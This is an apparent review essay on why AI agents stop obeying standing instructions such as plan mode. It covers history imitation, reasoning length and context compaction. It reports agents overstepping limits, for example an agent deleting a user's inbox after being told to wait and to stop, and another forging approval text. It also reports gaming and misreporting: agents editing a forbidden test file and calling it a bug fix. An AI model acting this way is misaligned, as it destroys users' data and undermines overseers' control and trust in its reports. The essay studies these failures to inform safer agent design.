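To test whether distance from the instruction caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply for nearly all the models. When they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies.

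Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence for imitation, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense cannot call its tools, so the test shows that models copy the form of earlier replies but not that they copy a goal. The repeated token, like Gamage's padding, also competes only weakly for attention. Both experiments therefore suggest that context length alone does little harm, but neither rules out that meaningful text competes with the instruction.

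*Inherited Goal Drift* makes a cleaner comparison in the same simulation. Several newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps while messages pressed them to abandon it. The researchers then had these models take over a 30-step session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. The number of steps and the type of pressure were the same as in the models' own sessions, so the behavior recorded in the history caused the continued drift. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered.

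An agent's history can lead it astray even when every action in it was correct. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small open models queues of ten items to process. In one task, the agent had to clean up old files without deleting any under an active legal hold. The seventh file was under such a hold. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose hold had been lifted, which the agent could correctly delete. The researchers measured the effect of that earlier file as

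Δ = P(violation | hold lifted on the earlier file) − P(violation | ordinary earlier file)

All 13 models were less safe after the file with the lifted hold, although for two of them the difference could be due to chance. In the worst case, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5 to 47.1 percent. These figures are from the settings that had the largest effect on each model.

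Tian and colleagues then edited the history, changing only the agent's earlier deletion to a skip. This made the agent more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same change to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. Since the length of the session hardly changed, this is strong evidence that the agents were following their own earlier decisions. Adding more precedents made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a long session.

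Most of the models the researchers asked also labelled the restricted item "allowed" just before acting on it. They had misjudged the item rather than knowingly broken the rule. When the researchers wrote each item's status beside it, at least 87 percent of the effect disappeared.

The task prompt never stated the rule about legal holds, so the agents had to infer it. A mode instruction states its rule explicitly, which may make precedents less influential. But an agent with an explicit rule still has to decide whether it applies to a given action.

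### Switching from editing back to planning

At the end of the running example, the user returns to plan mode with a second failing test. The history now contains a successful edit that the user wanted. Another edit would use the same tool, perhaps in the same file, to fix a similar error. It would be as similar to the permitted edit as a file under an active hold is to one whose hold has been lifted.

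Dilution should not be a problem immediately after the switch, because the harness has just added a new instruction near the end of the context. Any risk from dilution should grow later. Imitation is a risk immediately, but that risk may shrink as the agent reads files and writes plans without editing, because those steps become examples of obedience for it to imitate. Imitation can therefore help the agent keep obeying a mode that has been on for a long time. Arike and colleagues suggest this as a reason agents resisted outside pressure better when they never had to change goals.

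*Inherited Goal Drift* reports the closest experiment to this switch. Agents pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. The agents' own earlier trades stayed in the context. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

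The failures are consistent with agents imitating their earlier actions, but the experiment's design makes them more likely than in a typical coding tool. The researchers changed the system prompt at the start of the context without announcing it, so an agent had to notice that an old message had changed. Codex and Claude Code instead append a notice of the change. In *SEQUOR*, obedience recovered after a rule was replaced, which suggests that such a notice helps. However, the earlier replies in those conversations followed other formatting rules and were not examples of actions that the new rule prohibited.

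No published experiment appears to have measured this switch with an actual operating mode. It would need two versions of a session that end with the same plan-mode announcement. In one, the agent has made the first repair. In the other, the user has made the same repair outside the session, so the files are identical but the history contains no edits by the agent. The effect of the agent's own precedent would be

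P(edit | agent made the repair) − P(edit | user made the repair)

An experimenter could also repeat the measurement 1, 10 and 50 steps after the announcement. The risk should grow over those steps if dilution is the cause, but it might shrink if imitation is.

Imitation could also make an agent keep following a restriction after it has been lifted, because the history is full of plans after a long planning phase. The investment agents that kept their old stocks after their goal changed failed in a similar way, since they did not do what the new goal required.

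### How the strongest models compare

Some models' obedience hardly fades, and these models are not always the largest. Gemma 4 31B kept following the rules that Mistral Large 3, with more than 20 times as many parameters, increasingly broke. GPT-5.1 was the only model in *Inherited Goal Drift* that consistently recovered in all the investment tests. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the small models that Tian and colleagues tested, went from no violations to 17 in 1,536 runs after a correct precedent, a drop in safety of only 1.1 percentage points.

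A model that scores well without a history in its context may score badly with one. In the same experiment, Qwen3.5-9B violated the restriction once in 192 runs after an ordinary item and 45 times after a correct precedent. A test that started each run with an empty context would have made the model look almost perfectly safe.

In *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, three frontier models worked through up to 40 tasks in one continuous session. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate was within 1.7 percentage points of its rate on the same tasks in fresh sessions, and GPT-5.4's was within 0.3. DeepSeek v4 Pro's was 5.9 points lower. These figures measure task completion, not obedience, and the harness summarised older history in some sessions.

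When the researchers let coding sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of unsummarised history, all three models did worse than in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6's by 7.1 and DeepSeek's by 15.1. Very long contexts can therefore make even strong models do worse when nothing important has been deleted.

The agents' behavior also changed well before the context was full. On one set of tasks, they put in less effort from the second task onward. They reused scripts from earlier tasks along with any mistakes in them, such as stopping after 130 contacts. This looks more like carrying over past work than forgetting an old instruction.

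DeepSeek also changed existing test files 542 times in the continuous coding sessions, compared with 56 times when it did the same tasks separately. Froger and colleagues link these changes to broad edits it made early, after looking at less of the code. No mode prohibited these changes, but plan mode is supposed to prevent extra edits of this kind.

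## What extended reasoning does to a standing instruction

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is ordinary model output that special markers separate from the answer. An agent can write a new trace before every tool call, which puts the trace between the mode instruction and the action the instruction is meant to govern.

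Extended reasoning could help a model follow a standing instruction, because the model may restate the rule just before acting and work out whether it applies. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock task, for example, the model broke the rule far less often when it reasoned first. But a long reasoning trace also puts more text between the instruction and the action, which may weaken the instruction's effect through attention dilution. The model can also use its reasoning to justify an exception to the rule.

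### Reasoning before an answer

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran models on two benchmarks with and without reasoning. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. For the reasoning runs, the researchers told each model to think through the constraints step by step, then scored only its answer.

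Nearly every model followed instructions less well when it reasoned first. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B satisfied 75.2 percent of the constraints when it answered directly and 59.0 percent when it reasoned first. Only Mixtral improved on IFEval, and no model improved on ComplexBench. But most of these models had no special training in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2 percent with its built-in reasoning on, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. The large drops are therefore weak evidence about the models in today's agents.

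Reasoning helped models produce the right structure, such as valid JSON, and meet unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or when the model added something helpful that broke a rule, such as English text in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured "constraint attention", the average attention that the model gives to the words of the constraints while it writes the answer. If β is that average, the drop due to reasoning is

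Δβ = β(without reasoning) − β(with reasoning)

The drop was positive in most cases, and on average it was larger when reasoning had reduced compliance than when reasoning had improved it. The trace makes the context longer, so dilution alone would produce some drop. The difference between these two groups is more informative because both had a trace. However, it is only a correlation, and the published plots of it come from two very small models.

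### The dispute over length

If dilution caused these failures, longer traces should reduce compliance more. Li and colleagues tested this by correlating each trace's length with the change in compliance on the same prompt. On IFEval, the coefficients for 13 models ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, so length explained at most about 3 percent of the variation.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, using a benchmark called MathIF. They gave 23 reasoning models 420 math problems, each with one to three constraints on the form of the response. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only about half the problems.

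Three tests examined the effect of trace length. The first sorted the outputs of three models into six groups by length, and compliance fell as the traces got longer. This test is the weakest of the three, because difficult problems tend to need longer traces and the models also complied less on them.

Second, they made a small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Compliance fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight. This method changes reasoning length directly, but a model forced to continue may behave differently from one that needs more time.

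Third, they trained the same small model with different caps on response length. It met all the constraints on 19.0 percent of the problems with a cap of about 1,000 tokens and on 14.3 percent with a cap of 8,000, a difference of 20 problems out of 420. The scores at the two caps in between did not decline steadily as the cap rose. The longer cap also raised the model's average mathematics score from 28.7 to 39.8 percent.

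| | Li and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | General requests, mostly for writing | Mathematics, from primary school to competitions |
| Models | Mostly ordinary models told to reason | Models trained to reason |
| Source of differences in length | Natural variation between prompts | Natural variation, forced extension and training |
| Outcome | Change in compliance on the same prompt | Level of compliance |
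| Effect of longer reasoning | Close to none | Worse compliance |

Differences in the tasks and in how length was varied probably explain the disagreement better than the choice of models. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3 models on IFEval and found that trace length was only weakly related to success, positively for some constraints and negatively for others. One of those models, Qwen3-32B, had also complied less as length increased on MathIF. A trace about a hard mathematics problem is mostly mathematics, whereas a trace about an IFEval prompt can be largely about the constraints.

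Another experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that the length of the reasoning trace matters less than how close the constraint is to the answer. They added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the constraint. Although this made the trace longer, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all the constraints rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent. Its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's compliance barely improved, and its share of correct solutions fell from 51.9 to 30.0 percent. Repeating the constraint also emphasized it, so closeness alone may not explain Qwen3-32B's gain.

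### Which constraints gain and which lose

Senthil Kumar compared models with built-in reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights and task prompts the same. With reasoning on, the pass rates of five Qwen3 models fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20 percent of the prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, so the average understates how much the results changed.

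Reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as a word count. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on constraints that one stray character can break, such as "no commas", all lowercase or an exact closing phrase.

Senthil Kumar formed these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the grouping itself partly accounts for the contrast in those results. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent are a better test because the grouping did not draw on their results. Reasoning improved their compliance with planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and reduced their compliance with exact constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Overall compliance rose for three of the four models and stayed level for the other.

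Much of the loss on exact constraints came with longer answers, which give the model more chances to break a constraint. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about 2 points. In the formula for the risk over a whole session, extended reasoning would mainly increase n, the number of chances to fail, with a smaller increase in p, the risk at each chance.

Senthil Kumar also used activation patching, the method that Mouseli and Moayedi applied to file locks, to find out how early the outcome was determined. For each constraint that passed in one setting and failed in the other, Senthil Kumar copied internal activity from the passing run into the failing one and had the model write a new response. Each copy covered one component in one layer and included only activity from when the model read the prompt, before it began to reason or answer.

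At least one such copy reversed the failure in 52 percent of the cases with exact constraints and 31 percent of those with planning constraints. Changing how the model processed the prompt was therefore enough to restore compliance with many exact constraints, which suggests that a long trace was not the only cause of the failure. The benefit of reasoning for planning constraints seems to depend more on work done in the trace. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the exact constraints failed with reasoning on and the planning constraints failed with it off. Each case also counts as reversed if any one of at least 56 different copies worked.

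### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Models are poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning traces. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the same instructions for either the trace or the answer, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. The models complied in 15.6 percent of traces and 57.3 percent of answers. A designer who tries to remind a model of its mode by telling it to begin every trace with "plan mode is on" may therefore find that it often doesn't.

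Newer models do little better. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer, and they often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper on the same tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 percent of the time with instructions such as not mentioning the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics problem. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found a wider range in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, from 3 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B to 50 percent for GLM-5.2. Most failures started at the first word of the trace.

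These results concern how models word their reasoning, and a model that cannot avoid a word in its trace may still be able to avoid using a tool. OpenAI sees this limited control over reasoning as good news because it makes misbehavior harder to hide from a monitor. But a trace that omits a required mode label would be poor evidence that the model has lost track of the mode.

### Reasoning toward an exception

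When agents break a rule, they have often just mentioned it in their reasoning. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) classified 6,743 cases in which agents recommended a supplier that lacked a required certification. In 96.0 percent of them, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning and either presented its choice as an override or did not address the conflict. These agents had noticed the rule, but mentioning it does not show that they gave it any weight.

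Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used reasoning traces to find where obedience failed. They gave three models a rule in the system prompt and then, after zero, four or eight harmless exchanges, a user message that conflicted with it. On rules about format, Qwen3.6-35B at first failed mostly because its trace misidentified which instruction had priority. As the number of exchanges grew, its trace increasingly left out or misstated the rule. On rules about protecting secrets, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's violations followed a trace that had reached the right decision.

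Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that better reasoning can make agents more likely to break a rule, because it gives them justifications for doing so. Their scenarios put the goal and the rule in conflict, for example by banning flights when only a flight would meet the deadline. They also point out that a model's explanation need not reflect how it reached its decision. It is therefore unclear whether the justifications cause the violations or only accompany them.

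An experiment by Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, comes closer to plan mode because the agents were explicitly told not to edit a particular file. Each agent had to write a small program to a specification and was told that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. One of the five tests contradicted the specification, so no program that followed the specification could pass them all.

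Across seven models and 840 runs, agents edited the forbidden test file 27 times. Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 18 of its 120 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9; the other five never did. One of Qwen's reports described the edit as having "fixed a bug" in the test file. In 440 runs, agents left the test file alone and changed the program to pass the faulty test. This obeyed the ban on editing but broke the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol took this approach in 103 of its 120 runs.

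In 97 percent of the runs with either kind of cheating, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. Ozer and Nti then added one sentence telling agents to follow the specification, leave the faulty test failing and explain why. No agent cheated in the 280 runs with that sentence. Much of the cheating had depended on the original instructions leaving agents to choose between two goals. The experiment did not compare runs with and without reasoning, so it cannot show that reasoning led to the edits.

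*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on a task where they had to list ten well-known journal articles on a topic. Many of the best-known papers in the chosen fields had appeared at conferences. With reasoning, the share of entries that violated the journals-only rule fell from 74.8 to 13.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 66.0 to 26.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. But both models also more often passed off a conference paper as a journal article or invented an article, so a count of violations alone would have made reasoning look like a clearer improvement than it was.

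In plan mode, the agent can describe the repair instead of making it, an honest option that Niimi's task did not offer. But its reasoning could still lead it to misread the scope of the instruction and change the file with a shell command.

### From output format to tool calls

Results about commas and capital letters apply only partly to limits on action. An agent can break a ban on commas at any point in an answer, so a longer answer gives it more chances to do so, but it can break a ban on edits only by calling a tool. More reasoning therefore adds chances to break the ban on edits only if it leads to more calls, and an agent is unlikely to fill in a file's name and new contents through a one-character slip. The more important failures in plan mode are missing the rule, misjudging what it covers and deciding that it does not apply this time.

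Reasoning should help agents follow some standing instructions. Working out whether a shell command would change a file takes several steps, as does meeting the planning constraints that models followed better with reasoning in Senthil Kumar's experiment. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted a changed goal when it reasoned but consistently failed to do so without reasoning.

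Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested whether the amount of reasoning affects how well agents obey a limit on their actions. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did 14 office tasks at the lowest and highest reasoning levels compared, "low" and "max". Each task had a completion target that the agent could reach only with a forbidden tool. The agents never used that tool in 840 runs, and the median number of tool calls differed by at most one between the two levels.

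However, the median run at the "max" level contained fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning over 17 or 18 model turns, or roughly 25 tokens per turn, about one sentence. The experiment shows that these agents respected a clear ban in routine work, but it hardly tests long reasoning. No published experiment appears to have varied the length of reasoning before each tool call from a few sentences to thousands of words under a ban on edits.

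An agent that reasons a great deal may spread that reasoning across a session rather than do it in one long block before an action. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort was spread over many kinds of step, including interpreting results, checking work and recovering from errors. MathIF's longest traces, by contrast, came between a constraint and a single final answer. Each tool result interrupts an agent's reasoning and gives the model another chance to consider the mode.

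When the agent in the running example has reasoned at length about the second failing test and is about to call the edit tool, it needs to check only whether the call changes a file and whether the current mode allows that. Kariyappa and Suh found that models can be much better at answering a narrow question like this than at following the rule unprompted. When they told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and later asked for French, its compliance fell from 61.7 percent to zero as the number of exchanges in between rose from one to eight. When asked directly, the same model could still detect both the conflicting request and the response that broke the rule almost perfectly. The natural time for an agent to check a ban on edits is just before each call, but reasoning for longer does not guarantee that it will.

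## When a summary deletes the mode instruction

An agent can check an edit against its mode only while its context still indicates the mode. In a long session, the harness eventually replaces most of the context with a summary. If the summary leaves out the mode instruction, the model can no longer look it up, as it could if the instruction had only faded but was still in the context.

### From a full history to a summary

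*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold, which most products set at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. Once the count reaches the threshold, the harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The model no longer receives the earlier messages and tool results, although some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the current files.

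In the session with the failing tests, a summary might read: "The first test failed because a function rounded prices too early. That is fixed. The second test fails for the same reason. The next step is to fix it." An agent could finish the job from this summary but couldn't tell from it that the user has switched back to plan mode.

Summaries have to leave out nearly everything. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models summarised histories of about 100,000 tokens in an average of 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, prompt and type of session. Summaries of histories a tenth as long were nearly the same length.

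The wording of the request affects what the model keeps in the summary. Anthropic's default request is for a summary that provides continuity and includes "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and a ban on edits is none of these. OpenCode explicitly requests constraints that should persist, but Salle and colleagues found that models often left them out.

Their explanation is that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the rules, but it needs them to continue correctly. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study, adds that progress is easy to summarise as what the agent has done and what remains. A limit concerns something that should not happen, so a summary can omit it and still look like a complete account of the work. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them directly.

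A coding agent can also recover much of its lost history from the files it has changed. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents resume software tasks at the three-quarter point with neither the history nor a summary. The agents solved 71.9 percent of the tasks when they had the partly finished files, but only 15.6 percent when they had the original ones. But a project's source files look the same whether plan mode is on or off, so an agent that rereads them will find the bug again without learning that it isn't allowed to fix it.

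### The deleted inbox

The best-known case involves OpenClaw, an agent running on its user's computer. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her email instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post in which Yue described the incident on 23 February 2026, along with her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer to stop it.

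Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that the agent deleted Yue's entire real inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is her own diagnosis, and her post doesn't include the summary that would show whether the instruction survived. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

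Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction as Yue's. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

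The agent deleted nothing in any session before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations.

The experiment makes Yue's diagnosis more credible, although it can't confirm what happened in her session. In one of the experiment's sessions, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that trusted that summary would have had a reason to delete emails and no reason to wait.

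### How many limits survive

Wang and colleagues also measured how often limits survive compaction in general. Their benchmark, CONPACT (COMPINT in citations of an earlier version), uses 15 instructions, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf. They placed each instruction at the start of long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, then checked whether it remained after compaction. On average, 17 percent of the instructions did.

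That average covers eight ways of compacting a history, with very different results. Two of them write no summary and kept almost none of the instructions. The four that used open models to write summaries kept about 9 percent. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries kept about half, but the share ranged from 6.7 to 98.0 percent depending on the summary prompt and the type of session.

The chats were also artificial. Each one joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably have treated an instruction from the first as no longer relevant. But summaries also lost most instructions from research sessions that had not been stitched together. In another test, the best method kept 28.6 percent of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues.

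Salle and colleagues found that constraints survived much more often in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 constraints users had stated in 44 sessions with Claude Code and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81 percent, or about 75 percent according to a second, stricter judge. The sessions were more coherent than stitched chats, and many of the constraints described the product the agent was building.

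How often the summaries lost a constraint depended heavily on its type. They lost 6.2 percent of feature requests, which specify what to build, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of exclusions, such as files the agent should not touch. Plan mode combines an exclusion with an instruction about how to work, which is to pause for approval. If summaries lose text from the harness at the same rates as text from users, a mode instruction is among the types most likely to be lost.

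### What happens over repeated compactions

A very long session goes through many compactions, and each new summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues studied this process on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task has three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the user's first message.

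The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Across all their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. A person checked 110 of the summaries and agreed closely with the judging model. In most of their disagreements, the model had counted a rule as kept and the person had counted it as missing.

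It might seem that each compaction removes about a third of whatever rules remain. If each rule had an independent one-in-three chance of disappearing every time, the share left after k compactions would be

(1 − 1/3)ᵏ

By this calculation, about 1.7 percent of the rules would remain after ten compactions. But the tenth summaries still contained about 36 percent, so the losses are not independent. After the first summary, the decline was equivalent to losing only about 7 percent per compaction.

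Differences between models explain part of this, since a model that kept a rule once probably tends to keep rules. A rule that is already in one summary may also be easier to keep in the next, because the model reads it in a short text instead of a history of 100,000 tokens or more. Even 7 percent may be too high for a typical session, because the GPT models omit more rules than Claude and also compacted more often, so they account for more of the later summaries.

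A mode instruction that survives the first compaction is more likely to survive the next, but one that is lost stays lost unless something outside the summary restores it.

### When the rule is gone and the request comes again

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after a rule disappears. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a request that the agent could not fulfil without breaking the rule. Chen compared the agent's response to the same request with and without compaction:

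Δ = P(violation | compacted history) − P(violation | full history)

The experiment covered seven models and nine tasks, with 1,323 runs across all conditions. No agent broke the rule when the full history contained it. After a single compaction, agents broke it in 30 percent of runs, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When agents never received a rule, they took the prohibited action in 47 percent of runs.

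Chen also checked whether the rule was still in the summary. In 405 runs with five of the models, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38 percent of the time when the summary dropped it. Some of these runs included hostile text in the material the agent read, which can make the summary more likely to drop the rule. Majority votes by three judging models on 81 compacted runs gave similar rates of zero and 40 percent.

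To find out which model was responsible, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting | GLM-5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The model that wrote the summary affected the rate of rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. Averaged across the acting models, the rate ranged from 9 percent with GLM's summaries to 60 percent with DeepSeek's. Averaged across the writers, it ranged from 29 percent when Claude acted to 55 percent when DeepSeek did. Each pairing of writer and agent had only 15 runs, but the pattern is strong enough to show that GLM's perfect score in the main experiment came largely from its summaries. When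 GLM acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half the runs.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules that forbid otherwise normal actions, such as making a purchase above a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Plan mode resembles the company rules, because a coding agent has no general reason to refuse to edit a file.

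These rates come from very short summaries. When Chen allowed summaries of 300 words, 88 percent of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7 percent of runs. With 15 words, 23 percent survived and violations rose to 28 percent. The summaries that Wang and colleagues collected were closer to 300 words, which suggests that 30 percent is too high an estimate for a typical single compaction. Repeated compaction raises the rate, and violations in another of Chen's tests reached 78 percent after four rounds.

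### A missing limit and a chance to cross it

Ying and colleagues studied the same problem with a benchmark called FORGE-Bench. They varied three conditions independently: whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether the limits were missing from its context, and whether the simulated environment included a tool it could use to cross them. To remove the limits, they replaced the history with a summary that kept the goal but omitted the limits. The agent always had a permitted way to finish, which could mean reporting a problem and waiting.

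The 1,800 runs covered five models and 16 kinds of work, including email, software releases and refunds. The main experiment used six of those kinds of work. Its results show the share of runs, with and without pressure combined, in which the agent did something unauthorised.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55.0% |

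The zeros in the left column are unsurprising, because an agent cannot cross a limit without the means to do so. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent when the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available.

Agents crossed the missing limits in 62 percent of 250 runs across ten other kinds of work, in which they were under pressure and the forbidden action was available. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else about the task, the rate fell to zero. They then tested whether compaction itself was harmful, using four of the kinds of work with the highest rates. Agents crossed the limits in 87 percent of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it included them.

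FORGE-Bench cannot show how often summaries drop limits, because the researchers wrote its summaries to omit them. They also chose the tasks behind the 87 percent figure for their high rates, so 62 percent is the better guide to a typical task.

One of its tasks closely resembles plan mode. The user asks the agent to inspect a failed software release and prepare a plan for restoring the earlier version, but not to carry it out. If a preliminary check fails, the agent should report the problem and wait for the person in charge. In the shortened summary, the goal was to recover the service, the check had failed, and a direct way to restore the earlier version was available. The agent carried out the restoration in all 25 runs.

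This summary omitted the prohibition and also changed the goal from the plan the user wanted to recovery. With the limits added beneath that changed goal, none of the 25 runs carried out the restoration, so the limits were enough to stop the agents. But nobody tested a summary that kept "prepare a plan" and omitted only the ban, so the changed goal may have caused some of the violations. A summary that keeps the request "fix the test" but drops plan mode changes the goal in the same way.

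### What a dropped rule proves about behaviour

A missing rule is not evidence of a violation. The user may never make a request that conflicts with it, or the agent may behave acceptably for some other reason. The overall risk after compaction combines how often rules disappear with how agents behave in each case:

P(violation) = P(lost) × P(violation | lost) + P(kept) × P(violation | kept)

The table compares these quantities across the experiments.

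| Test | Rules lost | Violations when lost | Violations when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 75% | 37% | 8% |
| Company and safety rules (Chen) | 78% | 38% | 0% |
| FORGE-Bench, ten kinds of work (Ying and colleagues) | All, by design | 62% | 0% |
| Real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 19% | 29% | 19% |
| ProgramBench (Salle and colleagues) | 79% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

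Salle and colleagues' results come closest to ordinary work, but they don't establish that losing a rule leads to more violations. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost rules that later became relevant, compared with 26 of 137 that the summaries had kept. On ProgramBench, a violation followed in 23 of the 3,940 cases where a summary had dropped a rule and in 3 of the 1,040 where it had kept one. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also committed most of its violations before any summary was made, so a lost rule could not have caused them.

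The low rates on ProgramBench are consistent with the high ones elsewhere. Chen ended every run with a request that conflicted with the rule, and Ying and colleagues always offered the agents a forbidden tool in the runs shown here. But an agent rebuilding a program on ProgramBench may work for hours without any reason to download the original.

Plan mode is probably closer to the tests with high rates. When plan mode is only a text instruction, the edit tool is always available, and almost every coding task gives the agent a reason to use it. But no published experiment appears to have deleted a plan mode instruction by compaction and counted the edits that followed.

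### Why this is not disobedience

An agent that edits a file after a summary deletes the mode instruction breaks the user's rule, but this isn't disobedience, because the agent could no longer read the instruction. It can only guess the mode from other clues, such as a missing edit tool or a phrase in the summary.

Most of the deletions after compaction in the inbox experiment were of this kind, because the summary no longer contained the instruction. But in 13 sessions, the agent deleted email after the researchers had repeated the instruction. In one of these, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

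Models still differ in what they do when they don't know the limits. In one FORGE-Bench task, the user asks for a recommendation about abusive accounts and forbids the agent to suspend them. When the summary omitted the ban, Tencent's hy4-preview drafted the recommendation and asked for approval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafted it and suspended five accounts. Across the ten kinds of work, hy4-preview violated limits missing from the summary in 30 percent of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 92 percent. An agent that asks before taking consequential actions can therefore protect the user even when it does not know its mode.

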